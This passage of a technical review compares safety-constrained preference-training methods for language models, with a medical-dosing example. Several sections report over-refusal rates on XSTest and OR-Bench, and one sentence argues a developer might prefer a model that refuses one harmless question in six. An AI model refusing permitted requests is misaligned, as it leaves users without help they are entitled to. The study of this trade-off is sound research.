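Suppose a patient has missed two doses and asks about taking three tablets at once. One answer gives confident instructions and has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4. The other sends the patient to a pharmacist and has a reward of 2 and a cost of −3. With λ = 0.4, the combined scores are 3.4 and 3.2, so the relabelling marks the dangerous answer as preferred 55 times in 100. With λ = 1, the scores are 1 and 5, and the relabelling marks the pharmacist answer as preferred 98 times in 100.

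The procedure has a mathematical guarantee. The objective is concave in the policy's probabilities and the average cost is linear in them, so the best policy within the cost limit is also the best policy for the right value of λ, which can be found by adjusting λ step by step. Liu, Zheng and Sun also prove that each DPO run reaches the optimum for its λ if the relabelled dataset is large enough and fits the combined scores perfectly. Neither result fully applies to a neural network, whose objective is not concave in its weights. The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues credits C-DPO with "explicit safety guarantees", but these concern average cost as the cost model measures it.

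The experiments used Llama-2-7B. A reward model and a cost model scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels.

| | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| Plain DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
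| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Plain DPO had the highest reward and the highest cost. Both C-DPO models met the cost limit of zero with far more reward than Safe RLHF. However, the Safe RLHF model was trained from a different starting model, Alpaca-7B, so the methods may not explain the whole gap.

Liu, Zheng and Sun consider λ = 0.4 the best setting because it gives the highest reward within the cost limit. But the resulting model's average cost is barely below zero, and costs vary widely between answers. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, the cost model rates nearly half of the answers as unsafe. They acknowledge that the objective focuses on expected cost and puts less emphasis on variance.

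### Helpfulness first, then safety

SACPO, a method from 2024, avoids the cost model by running DPO twice. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as aligning a model for helpfulness and then realigning the result for safety. The formula for the optimal policy shows why this can work, because the exponential splits into two factors:

π_ref exp( (r − λc) / β ) = [ π_ref exp( r / β ) ] × exp( −λc / β )

The part in square brackets, after rescaling, is the policy that plain DPO is meant to produce from helpfulness rankings. A second DPO run, on safety rankings, multiplies that policy by the last factor if it uses the model from the first run as its reference and replaces β with β/λ. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the second run would use 0.25.

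SACPO therefore needs only two sets of rankings. However, the developer can't tell from the two runs which λ satisfies a given limit, and has to try several and measure the results. The safety rankings also record only which response is safer, not by how much.

### SafeDPO

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to limits on average cost because even small violations can be dangerous. They instead require the cost c to satisfy c ≤ 0 for every response the policy could give. This is equivalent to setting the reward of each unsafe response to minus infinity, which gives it zero probability in the optimal policy.

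With such rewards, a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model would always prefer a safe response to an unsafe one. Kim and colleagues build this preference into the data. If the chosen response is safe, they leave the pair alone. If it is unsafe and the rejected response is safe, they swap the two. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. In the example of the missed tablets, the pharmacist answer would become the chosen one, no matter how much more helpful labellers had found the other.

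SafeDPO then trains on the edited pairs, with an offset Δ whenever a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response. It needs only a safety label for each response, not a reward model or cost model. Kim and colleagues prove that the offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged. After the swaps, the safe response is preferred in every such pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimises it with or without Δ. In practice, training stops at a finite margin, and the offset affects how large that margin is.

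The proof also covers a finite penalty C on unsafe responses. Suppose rewards span a range of 5, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives a safe response at least 1 per cent of the time. A penalty of 5 + 0.1 × log(99) + 0.1 × log(999,999), or about 6.8, then keeps the optimal policy's rate of unsafe responses below one in a million. Training a real model to come close to that optimum is difficult.

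Kim and colleagues trained an Alpaca-7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs with helpfulness rankings, safety rankings and a safety label for each response. A reward model and a cost model scored the answers to the test prompts. On the helpfulness scale below, the fine-tuned starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on the helpfulness rankings scores 10.

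| | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness rankings | 10.0 | 38.6% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 9.0 | 50.5% |
| DPO on safety rankings | 1.0 | 76.8% |
| DPO on safety rankings, Δ = 10 | 3.4 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 4.9 | 97.2% |

Removing the pairs that reward unsafe answers helped much less than swapping them. The researchers credit most of SafeDPO's success to the edited data, since the model was already very safe without the offset (Δ = 0), and they call the benefit of adding the offset to other DPO variants modest. That understates the benefit for DPO on safety rankings, where the offset cut unsafe responses from 23 to 6 per cent and also raised helpfulness. Helpfulness deteriorated when the offset was very large (Δ = 50).

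SafeDPO worked similarly on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with 95.5 to 97.9 per cent of responses safe. Human judges found a loss of helpfulness that the automatic judges had missed. Five annotators rated two responses from each model to 100 questions. They marked 94 per cent of SafeDPO's responses as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 43 per cent for the fine-tuned starting model. But they found only 50 per cent of the responses from SafeDPO and Safe RLHF helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the starting model.

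Part of that loss is appropriate because it comes from refusing dangerous requests. The XSTest benchmark tests whether a model also refuses harmless ones. It has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble them. One of the harmless prompts, for example, asks how to kill someone in a video game.

| | Refusals of harmless prompts | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness rankings | 0% | 14.5% |
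| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO eliminated the unsafe responses but refused 31 harmless prompts, while SACPO refused 6. The SACPO figures come from a model that SACPO's developers had released, so the starting points may differ. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, and their theory assumes that a refusal is always available as a safe response.

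That assumption is risky in medicine, where most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions. If an assistant refuses to tell a nurse the correct dose in an emergency, the patient can die, so a cost model for a medical assistant has to penalise refusals and omissions.

### Two criticisms from 2026

Nguyen and colleagues criticise SafeDPO for adding its offset as a heuristic. They derive the offset by penalising the reward directly, replacing r with r − Cs, where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. This is the Lagrangian with C as the multiplier and s as the cost, and it gives an offset of C(s_rejected − s_chosen). On this account, swapping and discarding pairs imitate the effect of a very large C, which would make training unstable if it appeared in the loss.

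Their practical objection is that DPO's logistic loss limits the influence of a safety pair. As with any offset, the gradient factor can rise only from 0.5 to 1. Their own method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), replaces that factor with

(R^1.2 + R^−0.2) / 4, where R = exp(−m) for ordinary pairs and exp(C − m) for pairs of a safe and an unsafe response

At the start of training, an ordinary pair still has a factor of 0.5, while a safety pair has a factor of about 10^15 with their preferred C of 30. They cap the gradient's size, which keeps such a pair from ruining the model, but ordinary pairs in the same batch would then contribute almost nothing to the update.

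BSO nevertheless produced both the most helpful and the safest responses when compared with Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. However, it was sensitive to its settings. Safety dropped when C reached 40, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed when the exponent rose from 1.2 to 1.6. Nguyen and colleagues mention unnecessary refusals as a danger, but the experiments did not test for them.

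Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) focus on those refusals in *Suan*. They fine-tuned eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and trained each on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table averages their results over the eight models. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct benchmark that produced an unsafe answer. A judge model scored helpfulness on AlpacaEval from 1 to 5.

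| | Attack success | Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest | Refusals of harmless prompts, OR-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.7% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO on safe-unsafe pairs | 9.7% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 3.2% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 13.8% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

SafeDPO refused too much on every model. It also made some models' answers much worse, with Gemma-2's helpfulness falling from 4.37 to 2.13. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small adapters on compressed models, at a learning rate 200 times the one Kim and colleagues used. Adapters usually need a higher rate, but the change of set-up might explain some of the decline. It can't explain the refusals, because Kim and colleagues found them too.

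Suan, the alternative, differs from SafeDPO in two ways. SafeDPO subtracts a constant from the difference in log-probabilities inside the loss, while Suan adds one, so Suan's gradient shrinks sooner once the model ranks a pair correctly. Suan also penalises the model when the probability it gives either response moves away from the reference model's. This penalty guards against likelihood displacement, a fall in the chosen response's probability during training, which Cherednichenko and Klypa observed in both DPO and SafeDPO.

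But attacks succeeded more often against Suan than against SafeDPO in all 32 combinations of model and safety benchmark. Cherednichenko and Klypa discount some of SafeDPO's scores because a model that writes poor text can't give an attacker useful instructions. Even so, a developer who cares most about rare disasters might reasonably prefer a model that refuses one harmless question in six to one that complies with one harmful request in seven.

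### One label for every kind of harm

A safety label can distinguish an overdose from a clumsy sentence, but not from a milder harm that is also unsafe. If the correct dose is 5 mg, a labeller would presumably mark both 10 mg and 50 mg as unsafe, so SafeDPO would discard a pair containing those two answers.

This loses nothing in theory, because the optimal policy gives neither answer, but almost 3 per cent of the trained SafeDPO model's responses were still unsafe. For those responses, it matters a great deal whether the patient gets twice the dose or ten times the dose, and the discarded pair was evidence of which is worse.

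Nguyen and colleagues list binary labels among the limitations of BSO. Their derivation would also work with a severity score, since nothing in it requires s to be 0 or 1. The offset would then be C times the difference in severity, which is close to what Viano and colleagues do with ratings. The rules for swapping and discarding pairs would have to change, perhaps to swap a pair only when the difference in severity outweighs the difference in helpfulness.

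Another option is to divide harms into categories. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) write in *Cat-DPO* that applying a single safety score uniformly to every pair can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Their method gives each category its own limit and adaptive margin. A developer could then set a stricter limit for dosing errors than for rudeness, although the dosing category would still contain both the 10 mg and the 50 mg answer.

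### When the average hides the worst cases

Even with better severity scores, a limit on expected cost would still be open to some objection. An error of cost 100 that occurs in 0.1 per cent of answers has the same expected cost, 0.1, as an error of cost 1 that occurs in 10 per cent of answers, so the limit allows both or neither.

Negative costs make this worse. In Safe RLHF and C-DPO, safe answers have costs below zero, so 90 very cautious answers with a cost of −1 each can offset nine dangerous ones with a cost of 10 each. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this problem with expected safety constraints "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Counting every negative cost as zero would stop the offsetting, but it would not distinguish the rare overdose from the frequent clumsy sentence.

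People disagree about whether developers should distinguish the two models. If a cost of 100 really means "as bad as 100 clumsy sentences", the models are equally bad by definition, and extra caution about the overdose counts its severity twice. One argument for extra caution is that nobody knows the right number for a death or a permanent injury, and an estimate that is too low does the most damage when the harm is most severe. Another is fairness, since better prose for other patients doesn't compensate the one who was poisoned.

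Conditional value at risk (CVaR) puts this caution into a formula. It is the average cost within the worst fraction q of cases. An equivalent definition, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, is easier to use in training. In terms of q it is

CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + average of max(c − η, 0) / q ]

where η is a threshold that separates the tail from the rest.

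For the two medical assistants, models A and B, the worst 1 per cent of 1,000 answers is ten answers. Model A's ten worst are all clumsy sentences, so its CVaR is 1. Model B's ten worst are nine clumsy sentences and the overdose, so its CVaR is their average cost, 10.9. The formula gives the same result for model B. With η = 1, only the overdose exceeds the threshold, and 1 + (0.001 × 99) / 0.01 = 10.9.

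| | Average of all answers | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.020 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.109 | 1.09 | 10.9 | 100 |
| Overdose in 0.1% of answers | 0.100 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Clumsy sentence in 10% of answers | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |

A is better than B by every measure in the table. The last two models tie on average cost and on the worst 10 per cent, and they differ only when a narrower tail is measured. A developer who uses CVaR therefore has to consider how often the feared error occurs when choosing q.

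The Lagrangian can also handle a limit on CVaR. For a fixed η, this is a limit on the average of a new cost, max(c − η, 0) / q. With η = 1 and q = 0.01, the new cost is 0 for a clumsy sentence and 9,900 for an overdose. C-DPO could use these costs in its relabelling step, with the developer updating η as the policy changes. The result would still depend on the severity scores, and heavily on the few highest ones.

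### Risk-aware DPO

Zhang and colleagues bring CVaR into DPO in a different way. Their Risk-aware DPO (Ra-DPO) treats a response as a sequence of decisions, one for each token. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a token is its own reward plus the average value of what might follow. Ra-DPO replaces the average with a risk measure Φ:

value of a token = its reward + Φ(value of the text that follows)

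Φ can be CVaR or the entropic risk measure, which gives bad outcomes extra weight by averaging exponentials. The measure is nested because the value of the following text is itself calculated with Φ, and this repeats to the end of the response. If Φ averages over the worst 10 per cent of continuations at each of two tokens, the result reflects roughly the worst 1 per cent of two-token continuations. This makes nesting more cautious than a single CVaR over complete responses.

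The next steps follow DPO. Zhang and colleagues define a token's advantage as its value minus the risk-adjusted value of the text before it. They maximise the advantage minus β times the KL divergence at each token, which gives an optimal policy proportional to π_ref exp(value / β). They solve for the value, add up the advantages over each response and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is

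−log σ(m − δ), with δ = β [ D(rejected) − D(chosen) ]

where D adds up a risk-adjusted measure of drift at every position in a response:

D(y) = Σ_t Φ( log( π_ref(z | x, y_<t) / π(z | x, y_<t) ) )

Here y_<t is the response up to position t, and z is a possible next token drawn from the reference model. If Φ were a plain average, D would be the KL divergence summed along the response, as in TDPO, an earlier method. A second version, Ra-DPO₂, multiplies the drift term by a coefficient and blocks the gradient through the chosen response's drift to make training steadier.

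The derivation starts from the variability of reward, but the rewards drop out, as they do in DPO, leaving a loss that contains only the probabilities of the policy and the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the next token "5" a probability of 99 per cent and "50" a probability of 1 per cent, and training changes these to 99.9 and 0.1 per cent. The log ratio for "50" is log(0.01/0.001), or 2.3. The average over both tokens is only 0.014, but the average over the highest 1 per cent of log ratios is 2.3. A tenfold cut in the overdose rate therefore counts as a large drift on this measure, and the figure would be the same if the two tokens were harmless synonyms.

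Ra-DPO therefore doesn't measure the severity of errors. Zhang and colleagues say they aim to control a different risk, which is that a model moves too far from its reference model during training and loses abilities it had. Staying close to the reference model may preserve a medical assistant's knowledge of drugs, but it also preserves any dangerous behaviour in the reference model.

Their experiments fit this aim. On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, Ra-DPO ranked preference pairs about as accurately as TDPO or better, and drifted less. Results were similar on Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, DPO scored 44.7 per cent, the two versions of TDPO 53.0 and 52.2, and the two versions of Ra-DPO 53.9 and 55.7, with errors of about half a point. Zhang and colleagues name both GPT-4 and a 12-billion-parameter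 Pythia model as opponents. The Pythia model is more plausible, because it is hard to believe that most methods beat GPT-4 with such small models. None of the tests counted severe errors.

It is also unclear how risk-averse these experiments were. The film-review runs used risk parameters from 0.95 to 0.99. If these follow the paper's definition of CVaR, 0.99 means averaging over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. Under another common convention, it means averaging over the worst 99 per cent, which is almost the same as averaging over all outcomes.

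### The tail of complete answers

To limit the harm in the worst 1 per cent of a model's answers, a developer has to know what those answers are. Reinforcement learning can reveal them by sampling from the current policy, whereas a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't record how often that policy gives each answer. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier reinforcement learning method, RA-RLHF, which applies a risk measure to complete responses instead of nesting it token by token.

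In the simplest CVaR version, the policy generates 1,000 answers, a reward model scores them, and the update uses only the ten with the lowest scores. Unlike Ra-DPO's drift term, these scores can reflect severity, but only if the reward model scores an overdose well below a clumsy sentence. If it scores the two about equally, the ten worst answers of model B are its overdose and its nine clumsy sentences, and the update treats them alike. A cost model trained on severity scores would score the tail better.

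The method is also wasteful, since it discards 99 per cent of the answers it generates. If overdoses occur once in 1,000 answers, 37 per cent of such batches will contain none.

The right value of q may differ between users. A risk-conditioned policy would take q as an input, so one model could learn several levels of caution. A hospital could ask for behaviour suited to the worst 0.1 per cent of cases, while a writer drafting a leaflet could ask for the best average. This policy would need even more samples than one with a fixed q, because it would have to learn from the tail at every level. It would also give users a setting that makes the model less careful.

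## Whether rankings carry information about severity

Severity scores are worth collecting only if rankings don't already contain the same information. Defenders of plain DPO think rankings do contain it, because labellers reject a serious error, such as the overdose, more consistently than a mild one, such as the clumsy sentence. For rankings to carry this information in general, agreement among labellers has to keep rising as errors get worse, and the errors they agree about have to be the harmful ones.

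### Saturation

Agreement cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the Bradley-Terry model comes close to that ceiling at quite modest reward gaps.

| Reward gap | Labels favouring the better response | One dissenting label in about | Gap inferred if 1 label in 100 is a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.11% | 4 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 95.26% | 21 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 150 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 485 million | 4.6 |

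A developer would need about 450 labels on a pair with a gap of 5 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one dissenting label, and about 66,000 on a pair with a gap of 10. The running example gives an overdose a severity of 100, which agreement among labellers could never reflect. If the clumsy sentence has a gap of 0.4, an error 100 times as bad has a gap of 40, and labellers would prefer the overdose less than once in 10^17 comparisons.

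People make slips far more often than that. The last column of the table assumes that labellers accidentally reverse one label in 100. True gaps of 5 and 10 then look like 4.1 and 4.6, and no gap can look larger than log(99), or 4.6. The earlier overdose example, in which one labeller in 100 had voted carelessly, gave this same gap of 4.6, so it may reflect carelessness more than danger.

Most developers don't have enough labels to get even that far. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair. Even four labels per pair would hardly help to distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, since all four labellers would agree 97 per cent of the time at a gap of 5 and almost always at a gap of 10.

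Defenders reply that agreement can still emerge across many similar pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested something close to this with reward models. They used two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair, and tried training on each person's label separately. The models favoured one response about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. On one dataset, the average predicted probability of the preferred response was 0.67 when no annotator had rejected it and 0.58 when most annotators had called the pair a tie. A model that predicted a distribution of rewards for each response, instead of a single number, was better at telling agreed pairs from divided ones. So the labels contained information about agreement that training with the usual loss did not capture.

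### The number of pairs needed

Saturation also affects how much data DPO needs. Viano and colleagues, whose RDPO adds rating gaps to the DPO loss, compare the guarantees for training with and without ratings. The known guarantee for DPO limits how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy on the RLHF objective. The shortfall is at most a constant times √(C × E), where

E = R² exp(4R) log(|Π| / δ) / N

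Here N is the number of pairs, R is the upper limit on rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C is larger when responses that a policy might give are rare or missing in the training pairs.

The exponential factor arises because labels rarely favour the worse response when the gap between the two responses is large. Raising R from 5 to 10 multiplies the number of pairs needed for the same guarantee by 4 × exp(20), or about 2 billion.

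RDPO's guarantee replaces E with the smaller of E and the average squared error of the rating gaps. If the ratings are accurate, the exponential no longer matters. For ML-RDPO, which treats each rating gap as a noisy measurement of the reward gap, the factor R² exp(4R) shrinks to at most R² + V, where V is the variance of the measurement error. Raising R from 5 to 10 then requires at most about four times as many pairs.

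In theory, noisy ratings do no harm, because RDPO's guarantee reduces to DPO's when the ratings are poor. But the developer has to set β₁, which lowers the ratings' influence as it increases, in proportion to the ratings' squared error, and nobody can calculate that error without knowing the true rewards.

The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the model can represent the optimal policy for any such rewards. It also restricts training to policies whose implied reward gaps stay within R. Both responses in a pair must be sampled independently from the same policy, which isn't the case in delta learning, where one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one. ML-RDPO's guarantee also depends on the assumptions that its loss makes about rating errors.

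These results are upper limits on error, so they don't prove that DPO needs billions of times more data. Viano and colleagues mention a conjecture that the exponential is unavoidable with a fixed dataset. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) proves that an algorithm can avoid the exponential by generating new responses during training and collecting preferences on them.

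A simple calculation suggests that a developer can measure a large gap better by comparing responses close in quality. Suppose two responses are 10 units apart, with nine others between them, each 1 unit better than the last. With 100 labels on each of the ten steps, a developer could estimate the whole gap with a standard error of about 0.7. If all 1,000 labels compared the two extreme responses instead, they would probably be unanimous, and the developer could not estimate the gap. There may be no such small steps between doses, though. If the correct dose is 5 mg, pharmacists would reject 10 mg almost as consistently as 50 mg.

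### Agreement and harm

More labels would reduce saturation, but agreement between labelers would still not measure harm. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, one that removes an obvious spelling error and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone prefers the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the improvements as equally important.

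Labellers can even agree more about the less severe of two errors. Suppose 99 labellers in 100 reject a spelling mistake, while doctors split 60 to 40 in favour of halving a drug dose for a patient with weak kidneys. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 0.41 for the dose. Suppose also that the spelling mistake has a severity of 1, that the wrong dose has a severity of 100, and that the majority of doctors has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The expected severity is then 60 for the full dose and 40 for the halved dose. Choosing the full dose therefore adds 20 to the expected severity, 20 times the severity of the spelling mistake, although the reward gap for the dose is less than a tenth as large.

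Experts may not split like this very often. The clinicians who rated medical actions for Wu and colleagues reached 95.5 per cent overall concordance on which were appropriate. Such high agreement makes backwards rankings less likely, but it also makes agreement hard to use for distinguishing severe errors from mild ones, since raters would agree almost completely on most errors of both kinds.

*Diverging Preferences* gives the defenders some support. More than three quarters of the disagreements it analysed involved factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, which suggests that people mostly disagree about minor matters. But safety was a factor in 16 per cent of the disagreements in one dataset, including one over acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

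Agreement also depends on how easily people notice an error. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) asked people which of two paragraphs contained more misspelled words, and 40 per cent of the answers were wrong. A misplaced decimal point in a dose could be just as easy to miss.

Some researchers try to infer preference strength from how quickly people choose. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), response times add information mainly when preferences are strong and people choose the same option almost every time. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compare times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people are faster than others. In simulations, their method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Speed may still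 be a poor guide to harm, since a labeller might reject a spelling mistake in a second but need a minute to judge a dose.

### Identical rankings from different preferences

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm with access only to rankings can always pick the model a developer would most prefer. Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer about a dose, and model 2 gives the better answer about storing tablets. A hospital would prefer model 1. The maker of a hospital video game, where no real patient takes the drugs, might prefer model 2 for its better prose. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their rankings are identical. The algorithm therefore has to choose the same model for both, which will be the wrong choice for either the hospital or the game maker.

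The result matters only if training has to make a model worse on one prompt to make it better on another, since a model that gave the better answer to both prompts would suit both customers. Whitfill and Slocum found this happening in a DPO run, where the loss rose on 27 per cent of the 100 validation examples they tracked while the average loss fell.

The proof also assumes that labels always reflect the true order. If labellers chose with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, the hospital's labellers would reject the overdose more consistently than the game maker's, and the two datasets would differ. Enough noisy labels on the same pair would then reveal the reward gap. This is the best reply to the theorem, but the formula measures each gap relative to the randomness in people's choices, and it assumes the same randomness for every prompt. If judgements about doses are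 ten times as noisy as judgements about spelling, a dose error with a gap ten times as large as a spelling error's produces the same level of agreement among labellers.

### Putting a price on improvements

Whitfill and Slocum call rankings ordinal feedback and measurements of the size of a difference cardinal feedback. To collect cardinal feedback, they had five people judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses and state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. No money changed hands. The labellers reported that naming a price made each judgement take 6 to 10 per cent longer. One price was 6.34, for a full answer about data structures instead of the text "#NAME?", and another was 0.13, for a more formal explanation of the nuclear family. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's prices by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

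Their method, Cardinal DPO (CDPO), minimises

(m − w)²

where m is the margin and w is the price. Apart from a constant factor, this is ML-RDPO's rating term with the price as the target margin.

They first tested CDPO with two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could decide which whole model they preferred. Training adjusted a single number, the mix of the two models. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods chose differently, CDPO was right 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent. Both counted as right if the labeller had no preference. Rankings were usually enough, but prices helped in many cases where rankings were not.

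In a second test, a reward model supplied exact reward gaps, and CDPO's average reward was 50 per cent higher than DPO's. Real labels are much noisier than those gaps. For the third test, Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the prices people had given.

| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
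| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained it on substance. However, both models ranked pairs barely better than chance. The results also varied greatly with β. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65 per cent of pairs correctly and DPO 50 per cent, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34 per cent correctly.

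CDPO also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prices. A fairer baseline would have used the squared loss with the same target for every pair. None of the tests counted severe errors, and the price a labeller puts on a better answer may not reflect the harm to a patient who acts on a bad one.

### When users want different things

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all labellers share one set of rewards. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) drop this assumption and give each user their own utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(k(u₁ − u₂)), where a larger k means that users follow their own utilities more strictly.

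A training method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users in that population get a fifth of the available benefit.

Suppose answer A warns about a dangerous interaction with another drug, while answer B omits the warning but reads more smoothly. Of 100 patients, 30 take the other drug and get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B. The other 70 get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The average utility is 0.30 for A and 0.07 for B. If k is 10, however, B wins 51 per cent of comparisons. A method that follows the majority therefore picks B, which provides less than a quarter of A's average utility, and collecting more comparisons from the same population would not correct this. If k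 is 1, choices are noisier and depend more on the strength of each patient's preference, so A wins 55 per cent.

If everyone had the same utilities, enough noisy comparisons would recover them and the distortion would be 1. Varied preferences cause a loss that remains even with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

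(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the same KL constraint, instead of fitting rewards. It would still choose answer B in the example, because its guarantee is the best possible only in the worst case. The table gives approximate bounds for large k.

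| | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | k/2 | k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between k and k²/4 | can grow exponentially with k |

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis. Both fit one set of rewards to a mixed population, and no single set can match every win rate. The fit is worst for responses that people seldom compared with each other, and a KL limit can restrict the policy to choosing between those responses. In some datasets where the two responses in a pair were not selected independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

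*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses in the training pairs and those the reference model usually gives. When the two distributions match, RLHF with a cap on rewards has a distortion proportional to k, which is the best possible up to a constant. This result is a reason to sample pairs from the reference model, but it doesn't automatically extend to DPO, which has no such cap.

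Distortion in real populations may be much lower than in the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. Their method, which can give different groups different responses, reduced this to 1.08. An assistant that knew which patients took the other drug could likewise give the warning to those 30 and the smoother answer to the rest, raising average utility from 0.30 to 0.37.

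### The case against ratings

Even if rankings omit severity, ratings might be too noisy to help. Shah and colleagues gave people seven kinds of task, asking some to estimate a number for each item and others to compare two items. Comparisons were faster and more accurate in all seven. For distances between cities, for example, direct comparisons were wrong 17 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for comparisons derived from numerical estimates. But this tests only whether ratings put items in the right order, which rankings are designed to do. It doesn't test whether rankings reveal the size of a difference.

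Ratings and rankings may also reflect different standards. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that people's ratings of two responses disagreed with their direct comparison in 58 per cent of cases, including cases where one method gave a tie and the other a preference. Annotators sometimes rated a denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison. If that happened with medical answers, ratings could hide the errors a developer wanted to find.

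Another problem is that people can use the same numbers to mean very different things, as the title of *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) suggests. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did, corrects for this only if everyone sees a similar mix of pairs. After that division, a pharmacist who judged only dangerous doses would have the same spread of scores as an editor who judged only clumsy sentences. Having both judge some of the same pairs would help align their scales.

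### A direct test

Developers could test whether rankings carry enough information about severity by training the same model on the same pairs with and without severity labels, then comparing how often each version makes severe errors on new prompts. The version without labels should have several rankings per pair, in case agreement among them reflects severity. A third version should use the same labels shuffled among the pairs, a control missing from the comparison of HSA-DPO with plain DPO. They would also need to tune β separately for each version and compare models at similar distances from the reference model.

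If the version trained on rankings made as few severe errors as the version trained on the actual severity of errors, defenders of plain DPO would be right that agreement is enough, at least for that kind of data.

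## Whether pair weights change the trained model

Giving the overdose pair a weight of 100 may not make the finished model differ from one trained without weights. Research on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, gives some reason to expect this. If a network can fit every training example, importance weights (factors that multiply the loss on chosen examples) affect it strongly at first, but the effect fades as training continues.

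### Weights that fade

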